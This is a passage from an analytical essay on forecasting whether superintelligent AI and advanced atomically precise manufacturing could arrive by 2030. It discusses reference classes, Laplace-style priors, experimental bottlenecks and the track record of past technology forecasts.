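In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) attacks this style of forecast, although he thinks superintelligence could come soon. He argues that the brain's computing power is little help in predicting the date, because an AI need not work the way a brain does and needs less computing power as people find better algorithms. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman replied that computing power had grown by many factors of ten while research labour had grown by only a few, and that hardware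 seemed to explain more of the progress.

Another commenter, Paul Christiano, used chess to test whether hardware or software mattered more. Modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware would have made the win more than 1,000 times cheaper. By the 1995 standard, then, hardware mattered more. But old programs couldn't reach the 2015 standard on any practical amount of hardware, so by that standard software mattered more. A trend in computing power is good evidence that AI will keep improving, but much weaker evidence about when it will reach a particular level, because that may depend on an algorithm nobody has yet found.

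### The reference class problem

The possible comparisons for ASI and APM range from 12,000 years of history to four government programmes. Choosing among them is like choosing between the kitchen builder's own record and the record of every kitchen in the city. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every event belongs to many classes with different success rates, and the rates themselves don't determine which class is the right one.

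Alan Hájek (2007), in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every main theory of probability. It is most obvious for people who define probability as a frequency, but people who define it as a degree of belief still have to decide which facts to take into account, and different facts give different answers. Believers therefore can't escape the problem by taking the inside view, and their "century in a decade" also rests on a reference class.

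In practice, people often choose the reference class that gives the answer they already had. A sceptic cites flying cars, a believer cites the atomic bomb, and both claim to be taking the outside view. Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, finds the phrase so misleading that he wants people to stop using it. He has heard it applied to extending a trend, deferring to experts, and feeling that an idea sounds too strange to be true. Experiments have shown that counting similar cases improves forecasts, and he thinks sharing a name with that method gives the others credibility they haven't earned. He still uses reference classes, but he wants forecasters to say which one they chose and justify it.

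Yudkowsky has suggested a test for when a forecaster can legitimately count past cases. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is only drawing an analogy. Someone who has bought Christmas presents late in nine of the last ten years can safely predict being late again this year. It is harder to say whether ASI passes. Unlike farming, atomic bombs and Moon rockets, it could do research, which is the difference that matters most for how fast progress goes, though those three have so little in common that ASI might still fit among them. APM passes more easily because there have been many new ways of making things, though it would have a new kind of developer.

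### A starting number from years without success

A base rate can also come from a technology's own record, which avoids having to choose other technologies for comparison. Laplace illustrated his rule of succession by asking how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing only that it has risen every day so far. Davidson applies the same reasoning to AI, treating each year of research as a trial that might have succeeded.

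After *n* years of failure, Laplace's rule gives the next year a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success, and so an (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of another failure. To find the chance of failing for *m* years in a row, we multiply the yearly chances of failure. Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of at least one success is:

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so it has gone 70 years without reaching its founding aim of human-level AI. Its chance of success in the next four years is 4/75, or 5.3%. Drexler published *Engines of Creation* in 1986, so APM has gone 40 years without success, and its chance over the same four years is 4/45, or 8.9%. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 0.5%, or one in 210.

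The two events are not independent, because believers expect ASI to lead to APM. If ASI were certain to lead to APM before the deadline, the chance of both would be 5.3%, the same as the chance of ASI alone and the highest it could be. Even 5.3% is generous for ASI, because the founders of AI were aiming at human-level intelligence, and ASI is much harder.

Oddly, the rule gives APM a higher probability than AI simply because people have been failing at it for less time. A technology proposed today would have an 80% chance of existing within four years. Davidson points out that in 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting months instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%. After 70 years the choice of unit hardly matters (counting in months gives 5.4% instead of 5.3%), but the absurdly high starting probabilities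 still inflate the result.

The remedy is to begin with a more sceptical chance. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *N*, and the forecaster loses confidence after each failure in the same way as before, the formula becomes:

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Setting *N* at 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central choice is 300, which in 1956 would have implied a 25% chance of AGI within a century. With that value, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is 4/373, or about 1.1%. The same *N* gives a chance of 4/343, or 1.2%, for APM. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about one in 8,000.

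This formula also undermines the popular argument that 70 years of failure are strong evidence that AGI is far off. Somebody who began with an annual chance of 1 in 300 already expected those failures, so they lower the chance only to 1 in 370. Nearly all the scepticism in the 1.1% comes from the starting assumption that AGI would probably take centuries, so that assumption needs its own defence.

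### Where one in 300 comes from

Davidson calls his starting chances "semi-informative priors". A prior is a probability held before looking at the detailed evidence, and his are semi-informative because they use a little knowledge about how hard such projects tend to be. He asks what a person should believe after going into isolation in 1956 and hearing each year only how much effort had gone into AI and whether AGI existed yet.

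He draws on four reference classes:

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** He lists 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he shades his estimate down to 1 in 300 a year, with 1 in 50 as an optimistic alternative.
- **Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020.** There were perhaps ten with the power to transform society, and he expected fewer than one of them to arrive in a decade. This suggests a starting chance below 1 in 100.
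- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** This is the class that gave the limit of 1 in 130.
- **Famous mathematical conjectures.** In a given year of research, about 1 in 170 of the unsolved ones fell. Davidson has the best data for this class but thinks it the least relevant, and the data come from a time when people did nearly all the work.

After 70 years of failure, starting chances of 1 in 300 to 1 in 100 imply a probability of 1.1% to 2.3% that AGI arrives by the end of 2030. An optimistic starting chance of 1 in 50 implies 3.3%. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

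The class of technologies that researchers are trying to build is also useful for estimating the probability of APM. According to a comment on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's summary of his work, the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and treatments that extend life indefinitely. APM belongs on that list. If each of ten such technologies had an 8.9% chance of arriving within four years, as Laplace's rule gives APM, the expected number arriving by 2030 would be nearly one. That would be an extraordinary rate, which is a good reason to prefer the lower figure.

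### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because a handful of people worked on AI in 1956 and many thousands do today. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation with two other kinds of trial.

One version counts each 1% increase in all the work researchers have ever done on AI as a trial, so going from 100 to 101 researcher-years counts the same as going from 10,000 to 10,100. This assumes that similar advances take more work as a field grows. A faster-growing field therefore gets more trials per year. The American research workforce grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, while Davidson estimates that AI research grows by about 11% a year. At those rates, one year of AI research contains as many trials as about two and a half years in a typical field.

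As of the end of 2026, that makes the past 70 years of failure count as about 174 years and the next four as about ten. With the same starting chance as before, the probability is 10/(300 + 174 + 10 − 1), or about 2%, twice the figure from calendar years.

The other version counts the computing power used to train the largest AI system so far. By Davidson's estimates, this grew by nearly 18 factors of ten between 1956 and 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3. Cheaper computing accounted for 11 of them and higher spending for almost seven. On one of his middle settings, AGI reaches a 50% chance after about 27 factors of ten. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest training run has grown a thousandfold since GPT-3 and grows another hundredfold by the end of 2030. That makes 21 factors of ten without AGI and two still to come, so the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 is roughly 2/(27 + 21 + 2),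 or 4%.

Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036, his target date, was 4% counting years, 8% counting research and 15% counting computing power. He gave each version a weight of 30%, kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% overall, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He says he chose the weights by intuition. Some of his inputs have already proved too cautious. His conservative case assumed that the most expensive training run before 2036 would cost $100 million, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than that.

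Counting effort raises the estimate for AI two- to fourfold, which still leaves it low, but it could raise the estimate for APM far more. Suppose AI matches the whole human research effort at the end of 2027 and then grows fivefold or 25-fold each year, the two rates MacAskill and Moorhouse use. Suppose also that effort on APM grew like that of a typical field from 1986 until the end of 2027, and grows as fast as AI after that. Three years at those rates contain as many trials as 115 to 230 ordinary years. A starting chance of 1 in 300 then gives APM a 25% to 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, up from 1.2%.

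Those figures are only illustrative, and they assume that thinking is as useful as laboratory work. But they show that the sceptic's formula can give an answer close to the believer's if it uses the believer's assumptions. Once AI can do research, the main dispute about APM is how much of the remaining work is thinking.

One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explanation of Davidson's method by the research group Epoch AI, calls the prior "useless" because nobody can say what the "first trial" at AGI was or how likely it was to succeed. Davidson agrees that research isn't a series of independent attempts. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his simpler model's. These results address the objection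 about trials better than the one about the starting probability, which remains a matter of judgement.

A more serious weakness is that the model's only evidence is whether AGI exists yet, so the AI of 2026 counts as a failure just as the AI of 1960 does. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Today it could make them too low.

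### Averaging and adjusting

The usual way to handle the choice of reference class is to average several, then adjust for the causes at work in the particular case. For ASI, the classes could be broken promises (1%), technologies that changed growth (3%) and crash programmes (33%). Their average is about 12%, or 2% without the crash programmes. The geometric mean of all three, which is the cube root of their product, is less affected by a single high figure and comes to just under 5%. The answer still depends mostly on which classes are averaged, though averaging makes that choice less visible.

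Adjusting for causes can make a larger difference. The adjustment is applied to the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If the evidence is ten times as likely in a world where ASI arrives by 2030 as in a world where it doesn't, a forecaster should multiply the odds by ten. That raises a starting probability of 1.1% to 10%, and one of 4% to 29%. A forecaster who thinks the evidence is only twice as likely should move from 1.1% to about 2%.

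The pace of AI research might justify changing the estimate. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes a METR study that Anthropic commissioned. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on standard tests improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the speed-up, with substantial uncertainty, to help from AI. If every year until 2030 counted as two, the 1.1% would become 8/377, or 2.1%. If the pace kept doubling, the figure would rise much further.

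There are reasons not to adjust too far on this evidence. It concerns one company, and Anthropic withheld what METR considered the most useful part. The scores may also exaggerate progress. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in *Lab vs. Life*, warn that the tasks easiest to test are the least like real professional work. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues from measured trends that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to set off an intelligence explosion, though he concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Davidson has since moved from priors to causes. His September 2026 article, published by Forethought, argues that shortages of data will slow an intelligence explosion but won't prevent one.

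Averaging cannot correct an error that all the classes share. If AI takes over research, as believers expect, every record of human projects could underestimate the speed of progress, and adding more such classes wouldn't help. The records remain a good guide, and the low estimates are still reasonable, if people or physical experiments continue to set the pace. Past cases can't settle which will happen, because no machine has yet taken over research.

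## The case for superintelligence first and nanotechnology years later

Some people who think ASI could well arrive by 2030 expect advanced nanotechnology only years afterwards. They accept that an ASI would think far faster and better than people, but they doubt that thinking is most of the work of developing nanotechnology, because somebody would still have to run experiments, build instruments and equip factories. The dispute is over how long nanotechnology would lag behind ASI. The prediction allows a lag of up to three years if ASI arrives at the end of 2027, but at most one year if it arrives at the end of 2029.

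### The returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), gives the best-known account of what would limit an advanced AI. Amodei was a biologist before he became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. This is a lower bar than ASI. He then considers which other resources such a country would lack. More intelligence might do little for a laboratory with too few instruments, just as more pilots do little for an air force with too few planes.

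The limits he lists are the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human constraints such as law, and the laws of physics. Allowing for these, he guesses that powerful AI would speed up the major discoveries in biology at least tenfold and deliver 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same hundredfold speed-up. This is because he expects a fixed delay. Researchers have to repeat experiments and redesign equipment some minimum number of times, which may take more than a year however clever they are. Over ten years, many projects can go through that delay in parallel.

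Amodei's forecast is for biology, where he thinks many, perhaps most, of the big discoveries don't depend on one another. APM looks more sequential, with each generation of machines helping to build the next, so a fixed delay at each step could matter far more. Amodei also considers mind uploading, or copying a person's brain into software, almost certainly possible but probably more than ten years away even with powerful AI.

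In a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader saw no way to be confident that these bottlenecks would hold, since AI would apply many times more intellectual labour to them than civilisation has spent on any topic. Amodei partly agrees. He expects AI to find ways round many of the limits eventually, for instance by developing cell tests that replace animal tests, but he doubts this would happen immediately.

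Amodei has kept to this view as AI has improved. In early 2026, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave roughly even odds that the country of geniuses would exist within one to three years, and said its effects would probably be fast but not infinitely fast. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He still gave five to ten years for curing most major diseases, which means 2031 to 2036. To arrive by 2030, APM would have to come before those cures, though a nanofactory could be demonstrated without a clinical trial.

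### Waiting for experiments

Suppose, for illustration, that people would need 50 years to develop APM and would spend 90% of that time thinking and 10% waiting for experiments and equipment. An ASI that thought 1,000 times faster than people would cut the 45 years of thinking to about 16 days, but the five years of waiting would remain, so APM would arrive about five years after ASI. An ASI that thought a million times faster than people would save only those 16 days. To bring the lag under a year, the ASI would have to cut the waiting more than fivefold. This is an example of what computer engineers call Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can be done.

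The wait depends on how many rounds of experiments must be done one after another and how long each round takes. A hundred rounds at three days each would take ten months. At two weeks each they would take nearly four years, and at six weeks more than eleven. Nobody knows how many rounds APM would need, which is one reason informed people can disagree so much about the lag.

Biology experiments are often slow because cells can take days or weeks to grow, and animal studies can take months. Work on molecular machines would not need animals, but it has other delays. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), an essay by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, points out that people have to order parts, wait for delivery, prepare samples and maintain equipment, and that they spend much of their time working out why the last experiment failed. An AI learning Go can play 100,000 games a minute,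 but laboratory experiments can't be run at anything like that speed.

Believers reply that an ASI could run many experiments at once. This helps most when researchers are searching through options they already know how to test. It helps less when the result of one experiment determines what the next should be, though an ASI with enough equipment could sometimes get around this too. If a process had three steps with ten options at each, the ASI could test all 1,000 combinations at once instead of choosing the best option one step at a time, saving two rounds of experiments. Each further step would multiply the number of tests by ten, so this works for short stretches of the chain but not the whole chain.

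An ASI could also choose its experiments better and learn more from each. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that researchers adapted from the immune systems of bacteria. Biologists had known about the bacterial system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The delay came largely from a lack of the kind of insight that an ASI would have in abundance.

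### What simulation can replace

The most direct way to shorten the wait is to replace experiments with calculations. The equations of quantum mechanics describe how atoms behave, but they are impractical to solve exactly except for very small systems, so chemists use approximations. Good approximations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. With the most common type, computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, so a system ten times as large takes about 1,000 times as long, or about 19 years instead of a week.

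One of titotal's examples shows how approximations can mislead. Researchers who hoped to build a nanofactory designed a tool that would press a pair of carbon atoms onto a diamond surface and leave them there. The tool can't grip by friction at that scale, so it has to form a chemical bond with the carbon and later break it. In simulations, a tip containing germanium atoms left the carbon behind in one run out of five, and a tip containing silicon never did. In a later paper's more advanced simulation, the germanium tip worked every time.

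Only an experiment could show which simulation was right, and nobody managed one. Philip Moriarty's team at the University of Nottingham, the only experimental group in the project, gave up on diamond after ten months. According to titotal, only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant surface, so the researchers would have had no practical way to tell whether an attempt had worked. An ASI starting today would need better microscopy to check its designs for diamond, although it could choose an easier material. The Nottingham team had some success after switching to silicon.

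Two commenters on the essay gave good replies about simulation. One observed that a few weeks is not long for an AI to wait for a calculation, and the other expected AI to find much better approximations. AI programs trained on accurate calculations can already imitate them with a fraction of the computing. But these programs are most reliable on problems like the ones they were trained on. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. No similar collection exists for machines that place molecules, because hardly anybody has built such a machine. Amodei makes a similar point about particle physicists, who have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them.

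Some systems are even harder to predict because small errors grow. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a million times more precise extend the forecast by only 20 days. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), accepts that such limits exist but doubts that people are close to them. He notes that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other forecasters predicted events 100 days ahead. He concludes that we can't rule out an AI becoming a dominant power within days or weeks.

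Engineers can also choose to build things that are easy to predict. Snodin suggests in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* that the very stiff machines of late-stage APM might be easier to model than the soft ones that would come first. If so, simulation would help least at the start, when an ASI would also have the least data.

### Protein design as a source of tools

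Yudkowsky's route to APM would use proteins as its first tools, and AI has become much better at designing them. With earlier methods, researchers often had to test thousands of designs to find a few proteins that bound to a chosen target. In 2025 Martin Pacesa and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 10% to 100% of the designs they tested from their program BindCraft worked, depending on the target. The same year, the company Chai Discovery reported that about 16% of the antibodies designed by its Chai-2 model bound to their targets. It tested at most 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one working antibody for half of the targets. At that rate, a single round of experiments lasting a few weeks can replace months of screening.

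These results shorten the first stage of the chain. Reliable binding proteins can stick to a target, but a molecular assembler must also pick up the right part, move it to a chosen place, join it on, let go and repeat this many times with very few mistakes. When Snodin wrote in 2022, nobody had shown a protein structure doing this kind of positioned assembly, which he considered perhaps the first step on the biological route to APM.

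The next step is the move from soft machines in water to stiffer ones. titotal doubts that biology would help much, since a wobbly protein is a poor substitute for the computer-controlled tip of a modern microscope and would face the same chemical problems at the surface. This is a strong objection to the diamond route. But a microscope has a single tip, while a test tube can hold trillions of proteins, so even imprecise machines might be useful if most of their mistakes could be filtered out. Soft machines might also do the whole job without stiffer ones, though nobody has shown that they could.

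### Laboratories that run themselves

If AI could run laboratories around the clock, each round of experiments would take less time. In one early version, the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, AI directs robots that mix and heat powders. In 2023 the lab reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Other chemists reanalysed the results and argued that none of the materials was new, which suggests that the system was better at doing experiments than at interpreting them.

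In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had used Ginkgo's automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways to make proteins outside living cells. It tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%. Automation made it possible to test an average of 6,000 mixtures per round, but GPT-5 still needed the results of each round to plan the next, and people still had to prepare some of the materials.

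Both laboratories improved or repeated kinds of chemistry that people already understood, using standard equipment and measurements. APM needs new kinds of chemistry, and instruments that can show whether a molecule has landed in the right place. An ASI would surely use automated laboratories better than GPT-5 did, but somebody would first have to build laboratories suited to APM. titotal calls that a massive undertaking in itself, in which the AI couldn't yet use nanotechnology.

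### Robots, factories and law

Building things takes time even when people know how. Amodei said in the interview with Patel that a data centre takes a year or two to build, and that he would add "another year or two" after the country of geniuses for AI to transform robotics. A laboratory for APM could be much smaller than a data centre, but it might need custom parts from suppliers with long waiting lists.

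An ASI could start work on nanotechnology without waiting for robots. Amodei (2026) argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI without a body could take control of existing robots, speed up robotics research, or pay people to do the physical work. A rich company with an ASI could hire some of the world's many thousands of laboratories within weeks.

The number of robots could also grow quickly. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI might transform physical production, predicts that AI will begin by directing human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robot factories would then take over and could double in number about once a year. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Over three years, annual doubling would multiply the robots by eight, compared with 1.4 at the old rate. A guest on Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI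 growth?* uses tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that an economy with free labour would double about once a year, even under heavy regulation. He doesn't think shortages of raw materials would prevent this.

These forecasts are radical, but they fit the middle view better than they fit the prediction for 2030. *The industrial explosion* puts nanotechnology last, after the robot factories, and Davidson and MacAskill use the same order in *When will AI transform the physical world?* If directing human workers takes a few years and the robot factories then need several doublings, an ASI built in 2028 would reach the nanotechnology stage in the 2030s. The essay allows, however, that AI might develop advanced nanotechnology early, without a robot economy to support it, which would speed everything up.

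Laws could add further delay, though less to APM than to medicine. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as examples of technologies held back by regulation or misplaced fear. He thinks COVID vaccines, which took nine months to win approval, could have been approved in about two. A company could demonstrate APM without permission to sell its products, so product approval might not affect the lag at all. But governments could restrict the experiments if they considered the technology dangerous.

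Laws that slow AI itself might matter more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. If four such steps separated current models from ASI, the waits would take up eight to twelve of the 49 months between the start of December 2026 and the end of 2030, leaving less time to develop nanotechnology after ASI. Legislation may come too late, however, because political institutions move far more slowly than AI, as Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

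### Published estimates of the lag

Few people have published a figure for the lag, and those who have define it differently. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects molecular nanotechnology, or something equally futuristic, a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts work. It uses the quotation to argue that forecasters should think harder about what building such things would involve. Snodin's estimate starts from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as farming or industry did.

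| Source | Starting point | End point | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, quoted by Epoch AI | A vast population of superhuman AI agents | Molecular nanotechnology or similar | One to two years |
| Manifold | AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task | A general molecular assembler | About 60% within a year, 9% in the second year, 30% later |
| Snodin | Transformative AI, arriving before 2040 | Advanced nanotechnology | 40% by 2040, if it is feasible |
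| titotal | 2023, with research at its current pace | Drexler-style nanotechnology | At least 60 years, if ever |

The Manifold figures, including the 51% on a lag of 181 to 365 days, are very weak evidence. Only ten people had traded, for a few hundred units of play money, so one enthusiast could have produced the 51%. Nobody can collect until after an ASI exists, so other traders have little reason to correct a bad price. Traders also put only 1.5% on "Other", the answer that covers an assembler being physically impossible or arriving before ASI. Snodin, who had studied the subject for months, thought there was a 30% to 80% chance that advanced nanotechnology wasn't feasible even in principle. His definition differs from Manifold's, but not enough to explain the gap.

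Snodin's 40% is more considered, though he calls his numbers speculative. It has to be converted into a lag, because transformative AI could arrive at any time before 2040. If we assume that the AI was equally likely to arrive in any year from 2022 to 2040, and that nanotechnology then had the same chance of arriving in each following year, a 40% chance by 2040 implies a median lag of about 11 years and a 17% chance of a lag under three years. If the AI arrived in 2035 instead, the same 40% would imply a median lag of about seven years and a 26% chance of a lag under three. All these figures assume that the technology is feasible.

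titotal's figure assumes no intelligence explosion, so it measures how much work remains at the old pace. Amodei's tenfold speed-up would turn 60 years into six. Finishing in three years would take a twentyfold speed-up, and finishing in one would take sixtyfold. Snodin gives a longer starting point, with a rough guess that researchers had covered 10% of the distance to APM in 35 years. The other 90% would take 315 years at that rate, so finishing in three would require research to go about 105 times faster. Believers do expect thinking to speed up that much, but these figures require the laboratory work to keep pace with it.

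Metaculus asked about an easier milestone than advanced nanotechnology in *Will molecular nanotechnology have been proven feasible by the following years?* Its 19 forecasters gave a 24% chance by 2030, 56% by 2040 and 77% by 2050. Nanotechnology can be proven feasible long before anyone builds a machine that makes products cheaply, so their chance for advanced nanotechnology by 2030 should be well below 24%.

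The lag also depends on how ASI arrives. If AI slightly below that level first spent two years designing proteins and running laboratories, much of the slow work could be finished before ASI arrived, and the lag might be short. If AI research sped up suddenly in 2027, ASI would come sooner but would start with roughly today's laboratories and data. An early ASI would therefore have more time before the deadline, but probably also more experiments left to do.

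## How long-range technology forecasts have turned out

Any date for ASI or advanced nanotechnology is a forecast, so the record of past technology forecasts helps in judging it. Researchers have graded several large sets of old forecasts, most of which looked 10 to 50 years ahead. In most of these studies, fewer than half the forecasts came true, though those about computing did much better than the rest. The percentages also depend heavily on the grader. Ray Kurzweil's admirers credit him with 86% accuracy, while a sceptic who checked the list they cited gave him 7%.

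### The 100 innovations in *The Year 2000*

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to grade the forecasts on a five-point scale. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" (the second-best grade) or better. About 45% met this standard.

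Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reviewed Albright's method and thought it reasonable enough that regrading the list would add little. The forecasts the experts rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were rated near the bottom. Andy Hines, a professional futurist, did regrade the list and counted 49% as clear hits and another 25% as close. He had hoped for better because his own and his colleagues' forecasts had scored about 67%.

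A 45% hit rate suggests that Kahn and Wiener were overconfident, because they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading, in which they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance of happening. He rejected it because the book adds 25 "less likely" innovations and suggests even-money bets on those, give or take a factor of five. Such bets imply probabilities between 17% and 83%, so Kahn and Wiener must have given each of the main 100 innovations a probability above 83%.

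That is extreme overconfidence. In tests of general knowledge, untrained people who say they are 90% sure are right 70% to 80% of the time. If Kahn and Wiener had given each innovation a 90% chance, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving each one a 50% chance.

### Computing against everything else

Albright also sorted the 100 forecasts into nine fields. In computers and communication, about 80% were right. None of the other fields, which included materials, aerospace, health and transport, did better than 50%. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped keep the trend going.

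*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) found a similar gap. It collected 81 statements about ground warfare in 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average grade was 0.76. Statements about information technology, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65.

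The overall figure of 0.76 is far higher than Albright's 45%, but the grading was generous. A system counted if it had passed its tests, was on sale or was in experimental use in any technologically advanced country, even if no army relied on it. Graders could also give partial credit. And because the statements came from several authors, some contradicted each other. In one forecast, aircraft would shoot down other aircraft with lasers, while in another there would be no laser weapons on air or ground platforms, so at least one of the two was likely to score well. The gap between the scores for information and physical technology is more trustworthy than the average, because the same graders used the same rules for both.

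Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, though they could not explain why. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, draws on the futurology of the 1960s to suggest that electronics is so exceptional that it has led people to exaggerate how fast everything else changes. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (2007), a review of American forecasts since 1950, reports a mixed record for manufacturing. Technologies for integrating production fell short of expectations in the 1980s, while some others greatly exceeded them.

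These results favour the AI half of the 2030 prediction, because AI is a computing technology and APM is a manufacturing one. Computing was predictable because forecasters could plot its price and performance, which they can't do for APM because no nanofactory exists. But the results support ASI less than they appear to, because the successful forecasts of 1967 mostly depended on computers and communications becoming cheaper and more common, not on their reaching a particular level of ability.

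### Why most old forecasts are hard to grade

Muehlhauser looked at long-range forecasting more broadly in 2019 and concluded that most old exercises teach us little. Many forecasts are too vague to score, like one from 1964 about "high-IQ machines", and even precise ones can be hard to check. One forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but two sources for the actual figure disagreed, and one of them covered only people aged 15 and over.

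A more basic problem is that few of the old forecasters said how sure they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Hardly anyone recorded what other informed people expected at the time, so we can't tell whether a correct forecast was brilliant or obvious. Most of the organisations involved had no plan to check the results, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful.

Muehlhauser had commissioned a larger study, hoping to learn more. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covered 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects, drawn from 16 documents and all made for at least ten years ahead. The research team could determine the outcomes of only 435 of them. One puzzling forecast from 1964 was that soldiers would carry a light rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942.

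In this study, a forecast succeeded if the event happened close enough to the predicted date, with a margin either way of 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. An event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of all the forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of those about technology and 12 of the 32 from *The Year 2000*. Among the larger groups, forecasts that extended a numerical trend had the highest success rate, at 48%. The rate was 16% for forecasts based on expert opinion, nearly all of which came from a single RAND exercise in 1964.

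Mullins concludes that every method beat guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time, but the evidence for this is weak. Expert opinion scored below 21%, and the statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing. Muehlhauser also doesn't find 21% convincing as a baseline.

### Is the record of futurists "fine"?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that people who predict the distant future are usually wrong. To test this, he asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade the predictions of three science fiction writers: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three had thought a great deal about technology but were famous for their stories, so choosing them did not select for people who happened to have been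 right.

Arb searched about a third of the writers' nonfiction and none of their fiction, and graded hundreds of predictions. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. His percentages leave out ambiguous predictions and near misses, which count as wrong in the last column below.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if the unclear ones count as wrong |
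|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Arb also rated how far each prediction went beyond the trends and expert opinion of its time. On the difficult predictions, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 right and 10 wrong, and Heinlein 1 right and 16 wrong. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would read documents on the screens of their telephones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

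Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein poor. He concluded that the record was good enough to justify taking AI forecasts seriously, since these involve far more work than novelists' casual remarks. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, gives Arb's more modest verdict that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

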